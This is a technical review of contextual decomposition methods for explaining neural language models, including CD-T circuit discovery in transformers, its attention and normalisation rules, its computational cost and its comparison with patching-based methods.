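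### The first test on a transformer

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a transformer with 12 layers, to classify film reviews in SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. BERT reached 92% accuracy, compared with 82% for their LSTM. They trained neither model on the labelled phrases, which they kept for evaluation.

To run SCD on BERT, Jin and colleagues chose not to split the softmax that produces the attention weights. A phrase therefore gets credit for the values that attention heads copy from it, but not for its effect on those weights. Hsu and colleagues later split the softmax in CD-T. Layer normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its spread, which depends on both the relevant and irrelevant parts. When the phrase was shorter than a set length, Jin and colleagues left this divisor whole, assuming that a short phrase barely changes it, and they report that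 this improved performance.

They then computed the correlation between word scores and the coefficients of a linear model, and between phrase scores and human ratings of the same phrases.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.233 | 0.307 | 0.623 | 0.473 |
| ACD | 0.305 | 0.370 | 0.250 | 0.186 |
| Occlusion | 0.223 | 0.408 | 0.649 | 0.490 |
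| Direct Feed | 0.201 | 0.489 | 0.680 | 0.559 |
| GradSHAP | 0.507 | 0.599 | 0.702 | 0.540 |
| SCD | 0.548 | 0.602 | 0.715 | 0.566 |
| SOC | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.723 | 0.565 |

GradSHAP combines integrated gradients with ideas from Shapley values and gives each word a score.

On the LSTM, the repair did moderately better than CD. On BERT, it roughly doubled the correlations, and both CD and ACD did worse on phrases than deleting the phrase. The gap between CD and the repair was wider on TACRED, a dataset where the model must name the relation between two entities in a sentence. There, CD's word scores for BERT had a correlation of 0.005 with the linear model's coefficients, against 0.798 for both SCD and SOC.

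Two comparisons make the result less favorable to decomposition. SCD only narrowly beat GradSHAP on BERT phrases (0.602 to 0.599), although its lead was much larger on TACRED. SOC, the best method on BERT phrases, doesn't split activations.

### How much of the gap comes from context?

Both measures ignore the rest of the sentence, an objection Arras and colleagues had raised about the sentiment tests on LSTMs. The measures therefore favour any method that gives a phrase the same score in every sentence, which is the property Jin and colleagues wanted to add.

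One of their checks suggests that context explains only part of CD's low correlations. They averaged each word's scores over all its occurrences in 2,210 test reviews, which should remove much of the variation from context. On the LSTM, this raised CD's word correlation from 0.623 to 0.696, close to SCD's 0.735 after the same averaging. On BERT, CD rose from 0.233 to 0.364, still well below SCD's 0.560. Averaging raised CD's phrase correlation on BERT less, from 0.307 to 0.376, but long phrases seldom recur, so there was often little to average.

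ACD's scores depend less on the context than CD's do, yet it did far worse on the LSTM. The cause may be how Jin and colleagues applied it. Singh and colleagues stated the rule β′ = σ(β) for the ReLU, but Jin and colleagues describe it as ACD's rule for activation functions in general. Since the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, a phrase that adds nothing to an LSTM gate's input would still have a relevant part of 0.5 in the gate's output.

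Sampling does seem to help. When Jin and colleagues padded the words around the phrase instead of sampling new ones, the correlations on BERT were much lower for the same N. But besides sampling the context, SCD changes the order of adding terms and the treatment of products, and they did not test the three changes separately. The figures support at most the conclusion that the original rules transferred badly to a deep transformer, partly because of context.

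A later comparison based on the network's own behaviour supports the same conclusion. In *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed the 10% or 20% of words that each method ranked highest and recorded how far BERT's probability for its predicted class fell. They averaged the results over SST-2 and MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The drop was 47.9 percentage points for ACD, 52.5 for leaving out one word at a time, and 62.5 for the best existing method, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's answers on altered copies of the text. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that this measure tends to favour methods that work by erasing words, so ACD was at a disadvantage. They did not include SCD or SOC.

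### Interaction as a measurement

Saphra and Lopez call their measure of how much two words depend on each other decompositional interdependence (DI):

DI(A, B) = ‖h_AB − (h_A + h_B)‖ / ‖h_AB‖

Each h is the relevant part of the hidden state for A, B or the pair, taken at the later of the two words because an LSTM loses information as it processes more words.

They also applied the measure to their artificial "either … or" rule. When the sequence between the two symbols was familiar from elsewhere in training, DI between it and the opening symbol grew as training went on and was much higher than when the sequence was unfamiliar. The probability of the closing symbol, computed from the relevant part alone, also rose with each symbol of the familiar sequence that they added to the chosen source. In the LSTM trained on unfamiliar sequences, the opening symbol alone was enough to make the closing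 symbol likely. Both results fit their conclusion that the LSTM trained on familiar sequences built the rule on top of sequences it had memorised.

Like CD, DI misses interactions that arise in nonlinear functions. In the tanh example, where A and B are the only inputs, DI would be zero. Interactions show up in DI mainly when they pass through a product of gate and content, and Saphra and Lopez describe the measure as based on gate interactions. They also say that any error in how CD divides credit matters crucially for DI.

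*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Saphra co-wrote, avoided the problem by measuring interactions without CD. It takes the model's output for the full text, subtracts the outputs with each of the two words blanked out in turn, adds back the output with both blanked out, and divides by the size of the full output. For the tanh example this gives (0.905 − 0.462 − 0.762 + 0) / 0.905, or 0.35 in magnitude, so it detects the interaction that CD's subtraction missed.

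They applied the measure to BERT and to GPT-2, which predicts each word from the words before it. In both models, words interacted less the further apart they were. At the same distance, words with a closer grammatical relation interacted more, and this effect was stronger in BERT. Words within a fixed expression such as "break a leg" interacted more than average pairs at all distances in BERT, but in GPT-2 only when they were further apart and further from the word being predicted. Saphra and Lopez had expected idioms to behave this way but left the test to later work. Since the grammatical trend also appears with this measure, the one Saphra and Lopez found in an LSTM doesn't seem to be a product of CD's rules.

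### One prediction or the model in general

The objection of Jin and colleagues has a good reply. Murdoch and colleagues presented CD as a method for "explaining individual predictions", and a phrase's effect on one prediction can depend on its neighbours. In the SOC example, "very" scores 0 on average, but it raised the score of "The film is very interesting" by 1. Someone who wants to know why the model rated that sentence positively needs to know about that increase.

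Jin and colleagues accept much of this. They note that context independence makes their method a global explanation, which describes a model's average behaviour, and suggest that analysts could combine it with local explanations of single predictions.

Global scores suit some tasks better. Jin and colleagues used theirs to extract patterns that a model treats as evidence wherever they occur, such as "chief engineer of the [ORGANIZATION]" for a person who holds a top position. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) averages SOC scores over a test set to list the twenty words that matter most to a BERT hate-speech classifier. Singh and colleagues had made a similar list of top phrases by averaging ACD scores over the reviews containing each phrase. The objection applies fully there, since those scores partly reflect the words that happened to surround each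 phrase.

In *Can I trust you more?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) treat independence from context as something to discover about a model. A round yellow shape may be the sun or the moon depending on the sky behind it, whereas "not" and "bad" together almost always make a sentence more positive. They measure an interaction in one input, then check whether it keeps the same sign across other inputs and whether reversing it at one input reverses it at the others. This seems better than requiring every score to be context-free, because a score designed to be the same in every sentence can't show that a model uses a phrase differently in different sentences.

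The reply justifies letting a phrase's score depend on context, but it doesn't fully justify the score CD gives. If a phrase adds 1 to the input of a tanh and the other words add 0.5, CD gives the phrase a score of 0.602. This is the average of the phrase's effect in that sentence (0.443) and its effect with nothing else present (0.762). An analyst explaining one prediction would want 0.443 instead, and one measuring the phrase by itself would want 0.762.

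## How does the transformer version split the output of an attention head?

Jin and colleagues ran CD on a transformer in 2020, but they still measured the contribution of a phrase in the input. CD-T measures what one part of the network, the source, contributes to another part or to the output. In principle the source can be any component, including an MLP or a single query, key or value vector. Hsu and colleagues used only attention heads, to compare their circuits with those found by earlier methods.

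They present the attention rules as a new extension of CD to transformers. They cite neither the BERT work of Jin and colleagues nor the 2021 paper in which Kersten and colleagues already split a softmax in the same way. Tracing internal components with CD does appear to be new.

The first version of *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, posted 1 July 2024) splits only the values that a head copies and leaves its attention weights whole. The final version, posted 2 March 2025, splits both.

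### The source as a deviation from a mean

A phrase has clear boundaries in the input, but a head's output is a single vector with no such boundary inside it. Hsu and colleagues take as relevant whatever they think has a counterfactual effect on the task, which is often the deviation from an average:

β = a − μ and γ = μ

Here a is the head's output on the current prompt and μ is its mean output over a set of comparison prompts. For indirect object identification, the comparison prompts have random names in place of the original three. For the task of completing a span of years, they contain impossible dates, and for a task about Python documentation, random variable names.

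The relevant part depends on the choice of comparison prompts. Suppose one number in a head's output is 5 on the current prompt. If its mean over prompts with random names is 4, the relevant part is 1. If its mean over unrelated text is 1, the relevant part is 4. The second value is larger because it includes what the head does for every prompt of this type, which the first leaves out.

Ordinary text has no obvious comparison prompts. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* when they applied CD-T to sentiment classification, and they describe the mean as a key dependency of the method. They averaged over equal numbers of examples from each class so that the baseline would not lean towards one of them. Suppose, for example, that a head outputs +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. If 90% of the comparison reviews are positive,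 the mean is 0.8, so the relevant part is 0.2 for a positive review and −1.8 for a negative one. With a balanced set, the mean is 0 and the relevant parts are +1 and −1.

This starting split resembles mean ablation, which deletes β and keeps γ. If every later step were linear and had no intercept, the relevant part of a later activation would equal the change that ablation causes there.

In real networks, the relevant part no longer matches the effect of deleting the relevant input, and an intercept alone is enough to make them differ. In the earlier example of a linear layer with an intercept, deleting the relevant input would lower the output by 6, but CD-T splits the intercept between the two parts in proportion to their size, which gives a relevant part of 6.6.

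Setting μ to zero instead makes the whole activation relevant, which corresponds to zero ablation. Hsu and colleagues tried both and found that the mean tended to give more faithful circuits on two of their three tasks and made little difference on the third, indirect object identification.

### The attention rules step by step

CD-T splits the linear layers that produce the queries, keys and values with the rule of Singh and colleagues, which gives each part a share of the intercept. Hsu and colleagues say this rule keeps the intercept from affecting the relative sizes of the two parts, which is true when the parts have the same sign. With an intercept of 1, parts of 6 and 4 become 6.6 and 4.4. But parts of 6 and −4 become 6.6 and −3.6, so the ratio of their sizes rises from 1.5 to about 1.8.

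The remaining steps contain the products. For a query at one position and the keys and values at every position that the head can see, the rules are

relevant score = (β_key · β_query) / √d

relevant weights = softmax(relevant scores)

relevant result = sum over positions of relevant weight × β_value

where d is the length of the key vectors. At each step, the irrelevant part is the true total minus the relevant part. A last linear layer turns the result into the head's output, and its intercept is shared in the same way.

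Suppose a head sees two words and its vectors are one number long (d = 1). Its query is 1, its keys are 2 and 0, and its values are 4 and 0. The source supplies half of the query and three quarters of the first word's key and value.

| Quantity | Total | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Key, first word | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Value, first word | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Score, first word | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
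| Weight, first word | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Weight, second word | 0.12 | 0.32 | −0.20 |
| Result | 3.52 | 2.04 | 1.49 |

The figures add up apart from rounding. The relevant score is 0.75 because only the product of the relevant query and relevant key counts as relevant. The other three products, which add up to 1.25, go to the irrelevant part. The same rule applies when the weights multiply the values, so the source gets 0.68 × 3 = 2.04. Murdoch and colleagues used this rule for gates.

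Apart from the shares of the intercepts, the relevant result is what the head would produce if it received only the relevant parts of its inputs. Singh and colleagues treated the ReLU in the same way. Mean ablation instead runs the rest of the network on the irrelevant parts and measures how much of the output is lost. In the table's example, the head would produce 0.56 from the irrelevant parts alone, so ablation would attribute 3.52 − 0.56 = 2.96 to the source, well above the decomposition's 2.04.

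Hsu and colleagues justify the starting split by its counterfactual effect, which ablation measures, but their attention rules measure the effect of the source on its own. These two effects are the same in a linear network but can be very different in an attention head.

### When the relevant scores are zero

If the source adds nothing to the query or nothing to the keys, every relevant score is zero. The softmax then gives every visible position the same weight, which is 0.05 if there are 20 positions. CD-T assigns these uniform weights to the source, whereas Murdoch and colleagues assigned the sigmoid's value at zero, 0.5, to the intercept.

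When the source supplies only a value, the score does not depend on the head's actual attention weights. Suppose the source puts a value of 5 at one of 20 words, and the head gives that word a weight of 0.9 for reasons unrelated to the source. The head passes on 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 of the source's value, but the relevant part is only 5 × 1/20 = 0.25. If the weight were 0.01 instead, the head would pass on 0.05, and the relevant part would still be 0.25.

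This case should be common when the source is a head's output at one sequence position, the finer level of detail that Hsu and colleagues count among CD-T's main advantages. That output changes the stream only at that position. Unless a head in between has carried the information across, a later head whose query is at another position has the source in a key and a value but not in the query, so the relevant scores are all zero and the relevant weights are uniform.

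The shrinkage alone may not harm a ranking of heads much, because on a given prompt it applies equally to every source of this kind. Losing the attention pattern is more serious, because two sources that write equally large values get the same credit even if one writes to a word the target head attends to and the other to a word it doesn't.

### A source that only changes where a head looks

Some heads matter because they redirect another head's attention. The printed equations give such a source no credit at all.

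In the earlier example, the head has scores 2 and 0 and values 4 and 0, so its weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and it outputs 3.52. If the source supplies the entire query and nothing else, removing it makes the query zero. Both scores are then zero, the weights are 0.5 each, and the head outputs 2, so the source raises the output by 1.52. Under the rules, however, the relevant result is 0, because the relevant weights multiply the relevant part of each value, which is zero. All of the 3.52 goes to the irrelevant part.

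The next table compares the two versions of CD-T when the source supplies all of each input named in the first column and none of the others.

| Inputs from the source | Change in output if the source is removed | Relevant part, first version | Relevant part, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Query and keys | 1.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Values | 3.52 | 3.52 | 2.00 |
| Query, keys and values | 3.52 | 3.52 | 3.52 |

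Splitting the attention weights as well as the values does not fix the problem in the first two rows, because the relevant weights still have to multiply a relevant value. In the third row, it makes the match with removal worse. The first version ignored any influence on the weights by design. Hsu and colleagues wrote there that splitting the values alone was easier to implement and produced reliable decompositions. On these examples, that simpler rule is at least as close to the effect of removal in every row.

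A score of 0 correctly measures what the source would do by itself, since a query with no values to fetch produces nothing. Counting every term that involves the source, as Jin and colleagues did for the gates of an LSTM, would give 1.52. Averaging the source's contribution over the two orders of adding the source and the rest, as the Shapley value does, would give 0.76. All three methods leave the total at 3.52, but only the last two would reveal a head that works by changing what other heads attend to.

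The circuit for indirect object identification that Kevin Wang and colleagues found by hand contains heads of this kind, which they named S-inhibition heads. These heads write to the last position of the prompt and change the queries of the "name mover" heads there, so that the name movers attend less to the repeated name and more to the other one. The keys and values at the two names do not contain what the S-inhibition heads wrote at the last position. Under the printed rules, an S-inhibition head can therefore get credit in a name mover's output only for what the name mover copies from the last position, which is not how the circuit works.

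Yet Hsu and colleagues did find three S-inhibition heads, along with what they call other "relevant-looking contenders", when they looked for heads relevant to the name movers at the last position. One plausible explanation is that the accidental route through the last position is enough for the ranking, because a head that writes a large vector there scores well whatever the name mover does with it. Another is that the program differs from the equations, as Murdoch's program for LSTMs did in two details. The result of 0 is derived from the printed equations and may not hold for the released code, in the repository CD_Circuit. Running that code on the two-word example would show which explanation is right.

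Hsu and colleagues also computed relevance to the name movers' queries, keys and values directly, and found the plots qualitatively similar to those for the heads' outputs. They suggest this is because CD-T passes relevance on from these vectors to the output. But the equations don't pass on relevance from a source that enters only through the query, so this can't explain the similarity in that case. The direct measurement is still safer for anyone who suspects a steering effect, because it stops at a linear layer. In the two-word example, it would correctly attribute the whole query to the source.

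### The steps the paper does not spell out

Between one head and the next, the two parts usually also pass through layer normalisation and MLPs. Hsu and colleagues give no rule for either in the final version. They state that attention is the only module that earlier work on CD did not cover, and refer readers to Murdoch and colleagues and to Singh and colleagues. Those papers give different rules for simple nonlinear functions, and their published rules for LSTMs and image networks do not cover layer normalisation.

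Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and intercept. The division is the difficult part. To keep all information about γ out of β, Kersten and colleagues normalise the relevant part as if it were the whole vector, and assign the rest, including the learned intercept, to the irrelevant part. *DecompX* (2023) instead splits every vector into one piece per input word and divides each piece by the standard deviation of the full vector.

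The difference can be large. Suppose the relevant part is (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) and the irrelevant part is (2, 2, −2, −2), and ignore the learned scale and intercept. The source has added very little to this vector.

| Rule | Relevant part after normalisation |
|---|---|
| Normalise the relevant part alone | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) |
| Divide by the full standard deviation | (0.05, −0.05, 0, 0) |
| Change if the source is removed | (0.05, −0.05, 0, 0) |

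The first rule makes the small contribution 28 times as large as the second does. It would also give the same result if the source had contributed ten times as much, because normalising a vector removes its size. In GPT-2 a layer normalisation precedes every attention layer and every MLP, so the first rule would reset the size of a contribution each time. Dividing by the full standard deviation keeps contributions in proportion, and here it also agrees closely with removal. A method that ranks heads by the size of their contributions depends heavily on this choice, and the published paper doesn't specify which rule it uses.

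For the MLP, the first version by Hsu and colleagues gave the averaging rule for the ReLU. The final version also leaves a gap here, replacing that rule with the general principle that terms which rely solely on β are relevant and all others are irrelevant. Its softmax rule applies the function to β alone, and doing the same for the ReLU would give the rule of Singh and colleagues. In the earlier example with β = 3 and γ = −2, the averaging rule gave the source 2 and the rule of Singh and colleagues gave it 3, while removing the source would lower the output by only 1.

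The choice matters for the two tasks that Hsu and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small, which has an MLP in each layer. It can't affect their third task, on Python documentation, because the model they used for it has only attention layers.

### Opposite signs

An appendix to the final version adds a rule to limit numerical instability. After many steps the two parts can become unstable, especially where they have opposite signs, and both can grow large while nearly cancelling, for example at 1,000 and −999. At such an entry, Hsu and colleagues set one part to zero and give the other the sum. They do not specify which part becomes zero.

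With β = 3 and γ = −2, the pair becomes either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The total is still 1, but the source's share drops from 3 to 1 or 0. The distortion is worse when β = −2 and γ = 3. The source lowers the activation from 3 to 1, but after the adjustment its share is 0 or 1, so the decomposition shows either no contribution or a positive one instead of suppression.

Opposite signs are not rare, because deviations from a mean average to zero over the comparison prompts, so some are positive and some are negative. Wherever the mean is not zero, the two parts will have opposite signs on some prompts from the first step. How often the adjustment applies in practice depends on where in the network the program makes it, which the appendix does not specify.

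### Is CD-T free of approximation?

Hsu and colleagues list "mathematical decomposition equations with no approximations" among CD-T's advantages over earlier circuit-finding methods. This is true of the sum β + γ, which equals the true activation at every step of the attention rules, apart from rounding error. The sum matches because the shares of each intercept add up to the intercept, and the irrelevant parts of the scores, weights and results are computed by subtraction. The adjustment for opposite signs also preserves the sum.

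As in earlier versions of CD, the division between the two parts is a matter of choice. In CD-T it depends on the comparison prompts, the sharing of intercepts, the softmax rule, the treatment of interaction terms and the adjustment for opposite signs. Hsu and colleagues use an intercept rule that they describe as one other researchers "heuristically adjusted". The rule also fits poorly with their general principle, because the share of the intercept assigned to β depends on the size of γ.

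The CD-T paper's comparison with edge attribution patching (EAP), which it criticises for approximation errors, is therefore uneven. EAP estimates the effect of a patch, so anyone can run the patch and measure how far off the estimate is, as Syed and colleagues did. The relevant part in CD-T is defined only by the rules that produce it, so it doesn't approximate anything. If CD-T is instead used to estimate the effect of mean ablation, as the starting split suggests, it is an approximation too, and in the query example it misses the whole effect of 1.52.

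Another reason for caution is that scores from different layers may not be directly comparable. Hsu and colleagues found that the typical relevance of heads to a fixed target can differ from layer to layer because of "the numerical effects of propagation". They divide each score by the average for its layer, and write that a scale with some intrinsic meaning would be desirable. Scores that measured effects exactly would not need this correction, because they would already be on the same scale in every layer.

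A direct test of the scores would take pairs of heads, replace the first head's output with its mean, and compare the resulting change in the second head with the relevant part that CD-T computes. Hsu and colleagues instead test the circuits found using the scores. Those tests can show that the ranking of heads is useful even if the individual scores are poor estimates of any causal effect.

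## How does the transformer version find a circuit, and does it need only one pass?

CD-T finds a circuit by working backwards from the model's output. It scores attention heads by their relevance to the output, keeps the highest-scoring ones, looks for the heads most relevant to those, and continues towards the input. It is a one-pass method only in the sense that it needs one pass per head, and each pass takes about as much computation as running the model once. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the first round takes about as much computation as 144 runs of the model on every prompt.

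### The search step by step

Hsu and colleagues first compute each head's mean output over the comparison prompts. The search, which they call Algorithm 1, then goes as follows:

1. Make the model's output the target.
2. For each head upstream of the target, run the model up to that head, split its output into the deviation from the mean (β) and the mean (γ), and carry both parts forward to the target with the splitting rules.
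3. Turn the parts that arrive at the target into a relevance score for the head.
4. Divide each score by the average for the head's layer, and keep the highest-scoring heads.
5. Drop any kept head whose removal improves the task score.
6. Measure the task score of the circuit found so far, with all other heads ablated. Stop if it is close to the full model's score, or no better than after the previous round.
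7. Otherwise, make the newly kept heads the targets and return to step 2.

The MLPs always stay in place, so the result is a list of heads that work together with every MLP in the model.

The printed pseudocode adds the kept heads to the circuit before pruning, and then prunes only the list of new targets. Followed literally, it would leave pruned heads in the circuit, which Hsu and colleagues presumably did not intend. In the text, they also describe a second way to prune, which removes the heads with the smallest impact up to a threshold, and mention that pruning was sometimes unnecessary.

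The analyst decides how many heads to keep in step 4. Hsu and colleagues tried cutoffs from the top 10% to the top 1%, which in GPT-2 small means from about 14 heads per round down to one or two. The distribution of scores varied so much that they could not find one rule for all cases. The first version of the method kept six heads every round, did no pruning, and continued until no earlier heads remained. To get a stable answer, Hsu and colleagues ran that version separately on 20 documents and kept the heads that appeared most often in each round.

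### From two parts to one score

In the first round, the target is the output, and the score is usually the task's measure of success applied to the relevant part of the logits. For example, in indirect object identification, if the answer is "Mary" and a head's relevant part is 1.2 for "Mary" and 0.4 for "John", the head's score is the difference, 0.8.

This works less well for the task of completing a span of years, where success is measured as a difference of probabilities. Computing that difference from β requires applying softmax to the relevant logits alone, which gives probabilities the model never computes. Suppose the first year ends in 50, and a head adds 2 to the logits of the 49 later years and nothing to the rest of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. Its score is about 0.006. If it adds 4 instead, its score is about 0.050, eight times as high. Heads whose contributions differ only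 in size keep their order, but the averages in step 4 no longer reflect those sizes.

From the second round on, the targets are heads, whose outputs are vectors with no built-in measure of success. Hsu and colleagues use the size of the relevant part relative to the irrelevant part, added up over the targets:

R(s, T) = Σ ‖β_t‖₁ / ‖γ_t‖₁

Here s is the source head, T is the set of targets, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The next table shows this calculation for two invented source heads, X and Y, and two targets with outputs (3, −2) and (1, 1).

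| Source | First target: β and γ | Ratio | Second target: β and γ | Ratio | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, −1) and (2, −1) | 2/3 = 0.67 | (0.2, 0) and (0.8, 1) | 0.2/1.8 = 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Y | (0.5, −0.5) and (2.5, −1.5) | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1.25 |

Y ranks first because it supplies half of the second target's output, although that output is small. The first version of CD-T averaged the absolute values of β over all the targets' entries. By that formula, X scores 0.55 and Y scores 0.50, so X ranks first instead.

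The ratio grows without limit as a source's β approaches the target's whole output, then falls as β overshoots it. If the output is a single number, 5, a source with β = 4 scores 4 and a source with β = 4.9 scores 49, but a source with β = 10 and γ = −5 scores only 2. Real heads write vectors with dozens of entries, and γ is unlikely to be near zero in all of them, so extreme scores should be rare.

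### Counting the passes

Hsu and colleagues say that one decomposition takes about as much computation as one forward pass, and often less, because the program can reuse saved activations from before the source and need not compute anything after the target. When the target is the output of GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has eleven layers after it and a head in the last layer has none, so the average decomposition covers 5.5 later layers out of 12. The program has to store both parts of the decomposition, but this takes less than three times the memory of an ordinary forward pass. CD-T needs no backward pass because it doesn't use gradients.

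One decomposition can treat several heads as a single source, but it then gives only one joint score for the group. Ranking the heads individually takes a separate decomposition for each. Hsu and colleagues searched for the indirect object circuit with 25 prompts, which required 25 prompts × 144 heads = 3,600 decompositions in the first round. For the year task they used 100 prompts, which required 14,400. These decompositions are independent, so a GPU can run many at once. This takes less time but the same amount of computation.

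Later rounds involve fewer heads. If the latest head kept in the first round is in the tenth layer, 108 heads come before it. The algorithm as printed decomposes these again, which is unnecessary because the splitting rules do not depend on the target. A decomposition that runs from a source to the output also produces β and γ for every head on the way, so a program that saved the resulting ratios could do all the scoring with 144 decompositions per prompt.

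Pruning adds more runs. Testing the removal of each of 14 kept heads takes 14 runs of the ablated model on the prompts, or up to 14 + 13 + … + 1 = 105 runs if the program retests the remaining heads after each removal.

The table below compares how much computation several methods need on GPT-2 small. Path patching isolates one component's direct effect on another. Kevin Wang and colleagues used it to find the indirect object circuit by hand.

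| Method | What it scores | Passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CD-T, first round | Heads | 144 decompositions |
| Ablating one head at a time | Heads | 144 forward |
| Path patching, one round | Heads | 288 forward |
| EAP | Connections | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| ACDC | Connections | Up to about 32,000 forward |

According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), patching k components on n inputs takes a number of forward passes proportional to n × k, while gradient methods such as EAP need a number proportional to n. CD-T scales like patching. Nur'aini and colleagues applied it to two Llama models with 512 and 672 heads, so a first round takes that many decompositions per prompt, each through a larger network. EAP would still take three passes.

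On 25 prompts, EAP needs 75 passes and CD-T needs 3,600. Hsu and colleagues still report similar running times, probably because GPT-2 small and its prompts are small enough to run in large batches. CD-T should be noticeably slower than EAP on a large model, where a single pass may nearly fill the GPU's memory.

Batching helps ACDC much less because ACDC deletes connections as it goes, so each test depends on the results of earlier ones and a GPU cannot simply run them all together. The number of possible connections grows only with the square of the number of components, although Syed and colleagues describe the number of passes as growing exponentially. ACDC still often took hours in the comparison by Hsu and colleagues.

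Another method, ACC++, needs only one ordinary forward pass. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes how it extracts a circuit without patching, by tracing the components that cause the model's attention decisions.

### Is it cheaper than ablation?

The first version of the CD-T paper claimed a twofold speed-up over path patching, because CD-T does one decomposition where path patching runs the model twice. Path patching ablates the source and runs the model once to find the targets' new activations, then runs it again with those activations in place to see how the logits change. On pathology reports, one round took 1 hour 52 minutes with CD-T and 3 hours 37 minutes with path patching, a ratio of 1.9.

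But the second run of path patching shows whether a change in the targets matters for the answer. CD-T doesn't test this and uses the size of β in the targets as a proxy. Plain ablation could skip the test too: an analyst could replace one head's output with its mean, run the rest of the model once, and record how much every later head and the logits change. This takes 144 runs per prompt, the same as CD-T, and the changes it records are real effects. CD-T therefore needs fewer runs than path patching because it measures something simpler, and its splitting rules need some other justification.

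They may do so when parts of a model compensate for a disrupted component. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) studied the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the correct name, and their backups, which become active when the name movers fail. Patching the name movers with activations from another prompt lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, because the backups took over. Patching the backups lowered it by 0.74, so a ranking based on patching would put them first. When the researchers also averaged over runs that held some later heads at their normal values to keep those heads from compensating, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

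CD-T changes no activations, so it can't trigger backup heads. In principle, this lets it measure what the name movers contribute in a normal run, using the same compute as an ablation, which would understate their contribution. Hsu and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it would be a better argument for CD-T than the number of passes.

### Splitting heads by position

A head can do different jobs at different words, and CD-T can score its output at each position separately. Hsu and colleagues point out that the compute required grows linearly with the number of units. The prompt "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" has 14 tokens, counting the comma, so 144 heads become 2,016 units, each needing its own decomposition. With 25 prompts of that length, the first round takes 50,400 decompositions.

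Long documents take far more computation. The pathology reports averaged 471 tokens, and the BERT model that classified them had 144 heads, which gives about 68,000 units per report. A single round therefore took almost two hours.

Searching fewer positions is the remedy that takes the least computation. When Hsu and colleagues examined the indirect object circuit by position, they used the earlier manual analysis to choose which positions to search. This required fewer decompositions, but a new task has no earlier analysis to follow. They also write that EAP does not support scoring by position. This seems to be a limit of the standard implementation, since one backward pass produces a gradient for every head at every position.

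### What the design choices cost

CD-T includes or excludes whole heads, while ACDC and EAP, in their original form, choose connections. Its circuits therefore show which heads matter but not how they are connected. β combines a source's direct effect on the target with its effects through heads in between. Suppose head A adds 0.3 to a score directly and 0.5 through head B. CD-T gives A a score of 0.8, but B's score also includes the 0.5, so adding the two scores would count it twice. If A's direct effect were +0.5 and its effect through B were −0.5, A would score zero and could drop out of the circuit, though both routes matter.

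Merging the routes also has an advantage, because it can keep the search from stopping too early. Suppose head A feeds B, B feeds C, and C produces the answer. A search that measured only direct effects would find C first, then B. With A still ablated, neither C alone nor B and C together could do the task, so adding B would bring no improvement and the search would stop. CD-T can credit A in the first round through its indirect effect. This fails if B or C uses its input only to compute its attention pattern, because the printed splitting rules give no credit for that.

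The ratio R uses absolute values, so a head that pushes the model towards the wrong answer can rank as high as one that helps. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it useful for finding heads such as the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. Those heads were found in the first round, where the score does have a sign, so that round presumably ranked heads by the score's absolute value.

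Nur'aini and colleagues wanted only heads that support the correct label. For each prompt they take the direction in the residual stream that raises the correct label's logit relative to the other labels, and score a source by how far its β points that way:

R(s, t) = (β · v) / ‖v‖

where v is that direction and ‖v‖ its length. Suppose v points along the first of two axes. A source with β = (−3, 1) has a size of 4 and scores −3, while a source with β = (2, 0.5) has a size of 2.5 and scores 2. If their irrelevant parts are about equal in size, the original formula prefers the first source and the signed one prefers the second. The signed score makes most sense for targets that write directly to the logits. A head early in a circuit may produce an output that means something only to another head, and its direction relative to v then tells the analyst little.

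The pruning in step 5 also removes opposing heads, which conflicts with the purpose of the search. Hsu and colleagues write that an ideal circuit should replicate the full model's behaviour, not get the best score on the task. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, and a circuit that includes the negative name movers matches it. If removing them raises the difference to 4.5, step 5 removes them, and the circuit then scores higher than the full model. If the score is 0 when all heads are ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.29. The search could avoid this by dropping a head only if that brings the circuit's score closer to the full model's.

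Dividing by the layer average corrects for differences in scale between layers, but it also removes real differences in importance. Suppose three heads in an early layer score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, and three heads in a later layer each score 1. After division, the early heads score 0.33, 0.67 and 2, and the later heads still score 1. The best head of an unimportant layer now outranks three heads that all contribute far more. With 12 heads in a layer, the highest possible score is 12, for a head that has all of its layer's relevance, so a layer in which many heads matter is at a disadvantage.

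Resetting the split where β and γ have opposite signs also affects the ranking. Without the reset, almost any source whose parts grew large and nearly cancelled would score about 1. The reset makes the relevance score depend on which part becomes zero. For example, a target's output might be (1, 5), with β = (3, 1) and γ = (−2, 4), so the signs differ only in the first entry.

| Treatment of the first entry | β | γ | R |
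|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | (3, 1) | (−2, 4) | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Set γ to zero | (1, 1) | (0, 4) | 2/4 = 0.50 |
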